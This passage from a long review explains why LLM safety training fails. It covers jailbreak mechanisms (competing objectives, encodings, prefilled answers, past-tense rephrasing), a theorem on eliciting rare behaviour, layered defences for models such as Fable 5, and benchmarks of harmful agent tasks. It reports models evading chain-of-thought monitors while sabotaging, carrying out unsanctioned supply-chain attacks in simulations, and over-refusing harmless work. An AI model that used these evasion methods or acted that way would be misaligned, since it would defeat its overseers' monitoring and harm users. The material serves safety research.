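Wei and colleagues also proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks, which provide much of the support for the fourth premise.

Developers train a model on several objectives that can compete. Pretraining teaches it to continue text plausibly, later training to follow instructions, and safety training to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean breaking a harmless instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way. In one test, GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful requests when given an instruction of this sort, and 6% when given a version that did not conflict with refusing.

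Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model or more data will not remove this conflict, because it comes from the training objective. InstructGPT's training, for example, penalized moving away from the reference model and rewarded predicting pretraining text. Both terms work against safety whenever the most likely continuation is harmful. OpenAI's newer safe-completion reward removes part of the conflict, since helpfulness cannot make up for a severe violation, but it does not remove the model's tendency to continue a text the way it began.

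The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues sent requests in a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, mostly could not understand them. GPT-4 could, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of them, so its greater capability had created a weakness that the smaller model did not have. Role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so scale changed which attacks succeeded without making the model uniformly safer or more dangerous.

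Wei and colleagues concluded from this that models need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Reasoning about a safety policy is arguably a step in that direction, because the model uses its full ability to decide whether to comply. That may be why deliberative alignment generalized to encoded requests. But reasoning was also a new capability, and within about a year attackers had exploited it by imitating a model's chain of thought. Wei and colleagues had predicted something like this when they warned that there would be more capabilities to defend as models scaled.

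The two causes remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so they relied on indirect evidence that attacks designed around the two ideas worked better than most others. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls this explanation a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood.

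### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

A more detailed account of what safety training leaves behind comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is therefore a product:

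P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the harmful answer. Training can bring the product close to zero by making h₁ very unlikely, without changing the probability of the rest of the answer given h₁. The model would then refuse reliably, but if anything got it past h₁, it would continue much as it did before safety training.

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The chat and pretrained versions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers could also make the pretrained versions look safe by starting their answers with a few words of refusal. This cut the share of test requests that drew harmful output from 68.6% to as low as 2.1% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

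Reinforcement learning tends to leave some failures uncorrected because it scores only answers that the model itself writes. Once a model opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one. The training sample lacks the unusual partial answers that an attacker might bring about, as well as unusual prompts.

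To test whether deeper training would help, Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 examples. In about half of the training draws, the answer was harmful for up to 100 tokens and then turned into a refusal. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
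| Attacker supplies the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Attacker optimises the prompt, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Attacker optimises the prompt, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Attacker varies how the model samples its words | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training worked best against the attack it most resembled, as a sceptic would expect, but it also made the other attacks considerably less successful, with little loss of usefulness. The first two attacks require control over the start of the model's answer. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, but a user of a closed product has it only if the interface allows it. Attacks that optimise the prompt don't require it once the attacker has a prompt that works, so deep refusal matters for closed models too.

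Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that training mostly changes the early tokens of an answer, because once the answer has begun as a refusal, even a pretrained model can predict how it will continue, and the later tokens teach it little. They prove this for imitation of written answers and for direct preference optimisation, under the idealised assumption that the continuation becomes almost certain. In real models they measured probabilities of around 0.5 for the exact next token, which is high for ordinary prose but far from certain. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes a similar concentration on early tokens to the structure of language-model training generally, including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

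Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after a long safe opening, so lengthening the opening would not prevent this. They suggest min-max training over positions in the answer, which finds the partial answer from which the model is most likely to go wrong and trains the model to recover from there. Their first version, which uses the worst of several random insertions, made models more robust to this attack and held up reasonably well against several others.

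Other recent methods also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as standard direct preference optimisation, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. In *SAVeR²* (2026), training a reasoning model with rewards for safe behaviour changed its predictions on harmful requests throughout the reasoning and the answer, but barely changed them on ordinary requests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives a reason to expect such methods to work. It finds that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful from harmless answers increasingly clearly as the answer goes on, so training may only need to connect that recognition to what the model writes.

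Shallow refusal therefore looks like a product of particular training methods, not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the alignment of current models as shallow. The training method it proposes has the model assess a request before answering, and spreads the effect of training across that assessment. Even with this method, when the researchers overwrote the model's decision at the end of the assessment, the reply became safer or less safe to match. Measurements like these compare a model's probabilities before and after safety training, which outsiders normally cannot do for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

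### A theorem about rare behaviour

Shallow training is a contingent fault that better methods might correct. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a more general claim. They argue that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

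P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

- P(s) is the probability that the model gives to a sequence of sentences s.
- P₋ is an ill-behaved component and P₊ is a well-behaved one.
- α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model reads any prompt.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The weight α is greater than zero. The ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved after any prompt, with an average score of at most γ on a scale from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), where γ is negative. Finally, the two components remain distinguishable: when P₋ writes another sentence, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under P₋ and under P₊ is on average more than some positive number d, however long the text already is. (Wolf and colleagues write β for d, which has nothing to do with the β in the training objective.)

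Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt of about

(1/d) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the model's average score falls below γ + ε. The proof uses Bayes' rule. A prompt acts as evidence about which component is producing the text, and after reading a prompt s the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

α / (1 − α) · P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds by at least e^d on average. The odds therefore grow exponentially with prompt length, and the length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

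In an invented example, the unwanted component has a weight of 10⁻⁶ and each sentence multiplies its odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The odds become even after about 28 sentences. If better training cuts the weight a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹, they become even after about 42. The table shows the probability that the unwanted component is in control.

| Sentences in the prompt | Starting weight 10⁻⁶ | Starting weight 10⁻⁹ |
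|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| 28 | 55% | 0.12% |
| 34 | 96% | 2.4% |
| 42 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 48 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The thousandfold improvement cuts the failure rate by a factor of about a thousand for prompts of 20 sentences, but makes almost no difference for prompts of 48. A developer who tests only short prompts could therefore report excellent results for a model that fails on longer ones. Agents routinely read far more than 48 sentences during a task.

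Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They could not extract a real ill-behaved component, so they used a copy of the model trained to behave badly. The fitted values predicted that the original model would become disagreeable after about three sentences, and it did so at roughly that point. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Disagreeableness is very different from helping with a crime, however. They also estimated that d was about five times as large in the chat model as in its pretrained version. If that is typical, reinforcement learning makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to elicit once a prompt points to it, though they offer this only as a conjecture.

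Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) found a similar pattern in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained models to suppress an ability, then tried to restore it with examples in the prompt. A formula based on the same kind of Bayesian updating accurately predicted when the ability would return.

### Where the theorem may not apply

The exact solution to the training objective lends some support to the assumption that α is positive, since no finite reward brings a response's probability to zero. But the theorem also requires a coherent component that behaves badly after every possible prompt, and a real model may not have one. It might have only scattered, improbable bad responses that stop being harmful after a sentence or two, especially if its developer has trained it to recover from harmful openings.

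The two components may also become less distinguishable as the prompt gets longer. Suppose the first sentence multiplies one component's odds by e^0.5, the second by e^0.25, and so on, with the exponent halving each time. Then no prompt, however long, can raise the odds by more than a factor of e, or about 2.7, and a component with a weight of 10⁻⁶ stays below three in a million. Wolf and colleagues extend their result to some cases of gradual decline in distinguishability, but a decline this fast would defeat the attack. Adversarial training on long prompts might produce such a decline by teaching the model to be more cautious after a long run of suspicious text. In the mixture, everything in the prompt is evidence about what kind of text the model is producing, whereas a well-trained assistant could take a user's sentences as evidence about the user.

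Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists. Every account also has a password that opens it, but the account is secure if nobody can find that password in a reasonable time. The proof constructs its prompt from the ill-behaved component, which an attacker cannot access directly. The experiment with Llama 2 shows that a substitute for that component can be good enough, at least for a model whose weights the researchers held and could retrain. How much effort the search takes for a closed frontier model is an empirical question, and adversarial training that multiplied this effort by a million would be very valuable even if it left α above zero.

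The theorem also scores behaviour one sentence at a time. A prompt that makes a model produce one bad sentence may not elicit a competent answer, let alone the many correct steps an agent needs to complete a harmful task.

The remaining reply is to reject the fourth premise. The usual safety training suppresses what a model learned in pretraining, but a developer can also try to eliminate dangerous knowledge, for instance by filtering it out of the pretraining data. If a model never learned how to make a particular weapon, no prompt can recover that knowledge from its parameters. This works best for specialised knowledge with few innocent uses. Much of the harm an agent can do requires only ordinary skills, such as reading files, writing code and sending messages, and a developer cannot remove those without making the agent useless.

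## The case that refusal is one safeguard among several

If a useful agent has to keep skills that can do harm, some input may lead it to use them harmfully. Many of the people who build and test frontier models accept this and argue that a model need not withstand every attack if the system around it makes attacks slow, expensive and easy to detect.

The clearest account of this position is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and it expects someone to find universal ones eventually. It therefore practises defence in depth, trying to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to produce, and to monitor its traffic closely enough to shut down any that work.

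A little arithmetic shows why visibility matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and each failed attempt leads the developer to close the attacker's account with probability d. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

s / (s + (1 − s) · d)

If one attack in 200 gets through and the developer never closes accounts, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If one failed attack in ten leads the developer to close the account, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to 4.8%, although the system is no harder to fool. But an attacker who uses 20 accounts has a 62% chance of at least one success. The argument therefore holds only if the developer can tell that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

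### The layers around a model

The first safeguard outside the model's own refusals is usually a classifier, a separate AI system that checks the user's messages or the model's replies and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Checking the replies helps when an innocent-sounding question gets a dangerous answer. A classifier only labels text as dangerous or not, so an attacker cannot exploit a conflict between being helpful and refusing, as Wei and colleagues did with chat models.

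A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text, instead of the text itself. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind with GPT-5.6 to detect abuse in cybersecurity.

Some misuse shows up only across many conversations, so developers also assess accounts. For users it considers high risk, OpenAI monitors more context, and Astra applies stricter refusals. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests.

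Agents need further checks on their actions. A developer can have the agent ask the user before it does anything consequential. OpenAI also runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and stops activity that looks unauthorised. The user may then be able to review the action in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but a task running through the developer interface ends.

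Developers also withhold the most dangerous abilities from most customers. OpenAI judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It opened advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers, then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The last layer is the people who respond when an attack gets through. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate new jailbreaks, and it retests each model on jailbreaks it has already fixed. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, attacked OpenAI's prototypes, then attacked them again after OpenAI had strengthened them. According to OpenAI, the two teams met about once a week over the summer and worked through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

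### What asking for confirmation adds

OpenAI has measured the separate effect of one safeguard, a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when to pause for the user's approval. It tested its models with and without the policy in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Each had a safe solution, but also chances to leak data or spend money without permission. The table gives the share of runs that OpenAI reports had a misaligned outcome.

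| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut the rate by more than half for each GPT-5.6 model. Most of Sol's gain came from purchases and other transactions, where unauthorised outcomes fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra gained little, and it leaked data at about the same rate with or without the policy. Astra also did better without the policy than any GPT-5.6 model did with it, so on these tasks whatever OpenAI changed in the model helped more than adding the policy.

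The layer also isn't fully separate from the model. The policy is text that the model reads, and the model decides when it applies, so an agent compromised by an attack may not request approval. If it does, the safeguard still depends on the user reading the request before approving it. The tests also included no attacker trying to defeat the policy, so they are better evidence about accidents than about security. Good results in an office setting don't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

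### How Anthropic protected Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is the most fully documented attempt to make a dangerous model safe for the public by adding safeguards. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes cybersecurity safeguards in which a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a second language model classifies it, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic can therefore set the probe to flag exchanges readily and run the classifier, which takes more compute, only on those exchanges. It trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, on imitations of the jailbreaks that most concerned it and on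 attacks from its own automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long agentic tasks.

On most interfaces, a request that the classifier blocks goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic can block more requests this way because innocent users still get a competent answer. An attacker whose request is blocked gets only what Opus 4.8 would have given anyway. Anthropic says that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback to Opus 4.8.

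Testers attacked these safeguards before and around the launch. Some worked on Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar protection.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
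| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five on another technique | One exploit of a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, nothing universal |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | None |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |

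The competitors had no access to the programming interface, so they could not automate heavily, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind and could split a task across as many as 400 turns. It completed 73% of short hacking tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic considers the tasks it still completed against Fable 5 simple and partly innocent. Even so, Anthropic expects the classifiers to hold for only "several days" against continuous attack by top experts.

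In another test, which did not involve evasion, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to develop browser exploits, after an average of 27 turns. With an agent, timing matters too, because a block does not undo what the agent has already done.

### Was Fable 5 jailbroken at launch?

Shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model was "liberated" and posted screenshots of outputs about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general, publicly available information. Anthropic added that nearly all language models have long been vulnerable to being coaxed past their refusals, and that doing so does not disable the classifiers, which run separately.

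The two sides define "jailbreak" differently. If a jailbreak is any input that gets help the model was trained to refuse, then talking Fable 5 out of refusing counts as one, and Anthropic hardly denies that it happened. If a jailbreak has to defeat the whole system and yield serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack, the screenshots don't show one, provided Anthropic described them correctly. Readers have to take Anthropic's word on that point, because it relied on its own review of the outputs and of recent usage. The episode is bad news for anyone who hoped refusal would be enough by itself, but Anthropic designed Fable 5 on the assumption that it wouldn't be.

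Amazon researchers found a second bypass that did get past the classifiers. They prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both down for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and public access returned the next day.

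Anthropic calls this jailbreak minor because of what it unlocked. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attack that breaches only the margin reaches tasks Anthropic would mostly like to allow. This defence is reasonable, but it requires an agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one, which did not exist.

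Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with its partners for rating jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can obtain it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak counts as informational. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, this would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero. Unlike a plain success rate, the scale accounts for what attackers can already do, though it would be more convincing if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

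### When layers fail together

Much of the appeal of defence in depth comes from multiplication. Suppose 10% of attacks get past a model's refusals and 5% get past its classifier. The share that gets past both is

P(both fail) = P(refusal fails) · P(classifier fails, given that refusal failed)

If the failures are independent, the last term is still 5%, and only 0.5% of attacks get through. But attacks that get past the classifier may also tend to get past the model. In the worst case all of them do, and 5% of attacks get through, ten times as many. A developer can't tell which case applies from the two separate success rates. In the earlier calculation, where one failed attack in ten ends the attacker's account, the attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is 4.8% if the safeguards' failures are independent and 34% if they coincide.

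How often other safeguards fail along with refusal probably depends on why the refusal failed. In some jailbreaks the model detects the harm but follows a competing instruction. A probe of the model's internal state may still catch this, since that state tends to differ between harmful and harmless answers even as the model writes them. If the attacker has disguised the request so well that the model doesn't detect the harm, the probe may have nothing to find. The same disguise could also get past a separate classifier, or the classifier could fail because it is less capable than the model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) raises the possibility that an attacker and a capable model could converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't decode.

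Other evidence suggests that the safeguards are independent of one another. 10a Labs found that Fable 5's classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together. A model judging each message separately could miss that pattern. The production safeguards around GPT-6.2 also stopped biological requests that an early variant rarely refused on its own.

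An attacker who can learn from partial success needs fewer attempts to defeat two layers. Suppose it takes 10 attempts on average to find a trick that beats the refusal and 20 to find one that beats the classifier. If the layers fail independently, an attacker trying blindly needs 200 attempts on average to beat both at once. An attacker who can see which layer stopped each attempt can find the two tricks separately and combine them, which takes 30 attempts on average. In practice the tricks may interfere with each other, so the attacker may need more than 30. Notices such as Fable 5's help honest users understand what happened, but they also give attackers some information about which layer stopped them.

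A safeguard can also weaken even if nobody changes it. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded while carrying out sabotage tasks. A more capable model can therefore refuse more reliably and still be harder to monitor.

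### The price of a universal jailbreak

UK AISI has the longest public record of attacking complete systems, and by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every one it had tested. The forbidden information these attacks extracted was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. However, the attacks had become harder to build. The institute measured how long an expert needed to build a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. The earlier model took 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the later one took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a novel attack.

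The comparison covers only two models, and a public weakness in the first explains some of the gap. It still supports the layered view better than the idea that models become robust as they improve. Across a range of models, the institute found almost no correlation between general ability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Resistance seemed to depend mostly on how much effort each company had put into its defences.

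Results from 2026 are mixed. In February, UK AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which reduces the skilled labour an attack needs. Trajectory Labs then spent about five days applying it to Fable 5's safeguards and made only limited progress. The Decoder reports that UK AISI needed only six hours to build a universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak also worked in multi-step agent tasks, and according to the same report, the institute could not verify OpenAI's final fix. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before that model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

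*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The figures differ more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. This is compatible with the institute's success against GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had patched those attacks by then and a few hours of rare expertise can achieve as much as a great deal of ordinary effort. Safeguards that stop most criminals by making a jailbreak cost $14,000 may not stop a government, which has more to spend.

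### Friction, trusted customers and thin coverage

These layers interfere with legitimate use. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes an IBM security researcher who found that Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post, and another expert reported that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. At launch, Anthropic diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. This happens partly because attackers are rare. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and a classifier diverts 5% of sessions, at least 499 of every 500 diverted sessions are innocent, even if the classifier catches every attack.

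Anthropic replies that the alternative was to keep Fable 5 from the public, and that it will narrow the filters as they improve. Most false alarms are also only an inconvenience, because the request falls back to Opus 4.8. But the customers who lose most are often security researchers and biologists, whose work could help defend against the same threats.

Developers answer them with trusted access, but this removes layers of protection where the model is most dangerous. Mythos 5 runs without Fable 5's cybersecurity blocks for its approved partners. A thief who takes over a partner's account, or a dishonest employee, faces far fewer obstacles than a member of the public. The developer does know who these customers are, can limit their number and still keeps their traffic for 30 days. These measures help, but mostly by catching an attacker afterwards. Until then, safety depends heavily on the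 model's own refusals, so developers who favour layered safeguards still have reason to want robust training.

Protection is also uneven across topics. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports UK AISI's finding that a universal jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests on the same model. In Fable 5's launch tests on harmful requests from 16 policy areas, 96.94% of its responses were harmless, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5 without the added safeguards. The new classifiers made no measurable difference because most of those requests lay outside the few subjects they cover.

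Concentrating safeguards on a few subjects is defensible if a single successful attack in those subjects could kill many people. Fewer innocent requests look dangerous in biology than in hacking, so a developer can also block more requests about biology with less harm to legitimate users. But agents can do a lot of damage through fraud or harassment, where refusal may be almost the only safeguard an attacker faces.

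An attacker who cannot break the best-defended model can turn to another one. UK AISI needed about 20 minutes to jailbreak an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers. The cost of building a model with a given ability has also fallen quickly, so dangerous abilities tend to spread to developers with weaker safeguards. AISI responds that strong defences on the leading models still provide an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know which abilities are coming and most attackers can't yet use them. About a week before Fable 5's release, Anthropic forecast that other companies could release models of this class with fewer protections within six to twelve months.

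## Does refusal learned in conversation carry over to actions?

When someone asks an agent to commit fraud or harass a stranger, the model's own refusal may be the only safeguard. Models learned to refuse mostly in conversation, where they decline by writing a sentence. An agent has to decline by not clicking a button or not sending a command, sometimes many steps into a task. In 2024 researchers began to test whether refusal learned in conversation carries over to actions, and for some leading models it mostly didn't. Developers now report that their agents behave better when given malicious tasks, but in experiments from October 2026, some models that refuse well in chat still behaved far worse in other settings.

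### Chatbots and browser agents in 2024

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, tested the same models as chatbots and as browser agents. Their test suite, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful requests, each with a chat version and a browser version. For example, one chat version asks for an email that would persuade someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version asks the agent to write the email to a particular address. The researchers built imitation websites for most of the tasks. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent, including attempts that didn't succeed.

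GPT-4o refused 88 requests in chat and answered 12, but it attempted 74 in the browser. Even if those 74 included all 12 that it answered in chat, it had refused the other 62 in chat. At least 70% of its chat refusals therefore did not carry over to the browser.

Agents built on other models attempted fewer of the requests. The GPT-4 Turbo agent attempted 67%, the agent built on o1-preview (an early version of o1) 13%, and the Claude 3 Opus agent 11%. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests by hand, the share attempted rose to 63% for o1-preview, 40% for Claude 3 Opus and 98% for GPT-4o.

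AgentHarm, from the same period, uses tasks that each need two to eight tools, all harmless imitations of real ones. The harm score is the average share of a task's checks that the agent passes. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave each model the plain requests, then the same requests with one fixed jailbreak, tried once.

| Model | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, with jailbreak | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, with jailbreak |
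|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.7% | 13.5% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 3.5% | 15.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 13.6% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 92.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it no longer refused, compared with 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks. Jailbreaks sometimes make a chatbot less competent, which limits their value to an attacker, but this one did not. The jailbreak had no effect on Llama 3.1 405B, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the test used a single template that nobody had tuned for that model.

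The group also rewrote 76 of the tasks so that a chatbot could answer them without tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% of the plain chat requests and 88.6% of the agent versions, a small difference. With the jailbreak it still refused 72.7% in chat but only 29.5% as an agent. A comparison using plain requests would have missed most of the problem, because the agent's refusals were nearly as frequent as the chatbot's and much easier to remove. (One of the four models in this comparison, Claude 3 Haiku, went the other way and resisted the jailbreak better as an agent.)

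### Which parts of an agent weaken refusal

Kumar and colleagues separately tested two of the differences between agents and chatbots, longer input and access to tools, and neither alone explained the gap in refusals. When they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, only Gemini became noticeably more compliant. When they gave the models imitation tools without the rest of the browser agent, the models refused about as often as in ordinary chat.

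In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added the parts of a web agent to GPT-4o one at a time. They counted a response as a clear refusal only when the model declined and stopped.

| What GPT-4o received or did | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| The harmful request alone | 100% |
| The request, repeated as the agent's goal in the system prompt | 93.3% |
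| The same, with actions chosen one step at a time | 73.3% |
| The same, with a record of pages seen and actions taken (the full agent) | 53.3% |

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Many agents copy the user's goal there to keep the model working toward it. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this weakens refusal because safety training rarely put users' requests there. Another possibility is that models learn to give the system prompt more weight than users' messages, so they are more likely to comply with a request that appears in it. Adding instructions about available actions to the system prompt had no effect on refusal unless the goal was there too.

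Choosing one action at a time lowered the rate of clear refusals more than planning the whole task in advance, which left it at 83.3%. The reason may be that the model judges each step by itself, and each step of a harmful task can look ordinary even when the whole plan would not. Many agents also have a model rephrase the user's goal before starting, which can make a harmful request sound milder. Without the rephrasing, the full agent's rate of clear refusals rose by 13.3 percentage points.

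These percentages come from ten requests, each run three times, so the first drop in the table amounts to two runs and each of the others to six. The order of the effects is plausible, but another ten requests might well change their size. On real websites instead of imitations, GPT-4o clearly refused only 10% of the time, yet it completed just 3.3% of the harmful tasks because the pages were too complicated for it. Current agents are far less likely to fail for that reason.

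### Refusals and the past tense

Refusal can also fail to carry over from one phrasing of a request to another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a model rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. According to a GPT-4 judge, GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rephrasing, and 88% within 20 attempts. A stricter judge put the last figure at 65%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0% of the direct requests and 53% within 20 attempts.

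The researchers then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on refusals of past-tense requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. They trained it on half of the harmful topics and tested it on the other half.

| Share of past-tense refusals in the added training data | Attack success within 20 attempts | Refusals of borderline but harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
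| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples was enough to close the gap, and the improvement extended to topics that the added training didn't cover. Over-refusal also rose sharply, although the researchers expect more data to improve the trade-off. The experiment trained the model to imitate written refusals instead of using reinforcement learning, so it is better evidence of what suitable examples can do than of what any particular reward would achieve.

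Refusal training in English does often carry over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect this is because models represent an idea similarly in different languages. Models must distinguish past from present to use the tenses correctly, so refusals learned in one tense may not carry over to the other. This would also explain why OpenAI's first reasoning models resisted some unfamiliar forms of request but not others. Deliberative alignment taught o1 to resist encoded and foreign-language requests, which its safety training had not included, yet o1-preview still answered 78% of the harmful requests in the tense study within 20 attempts, though often with less specific information. A model's resistance to one unfamiliar form of a request is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

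### Refusing in words while acting

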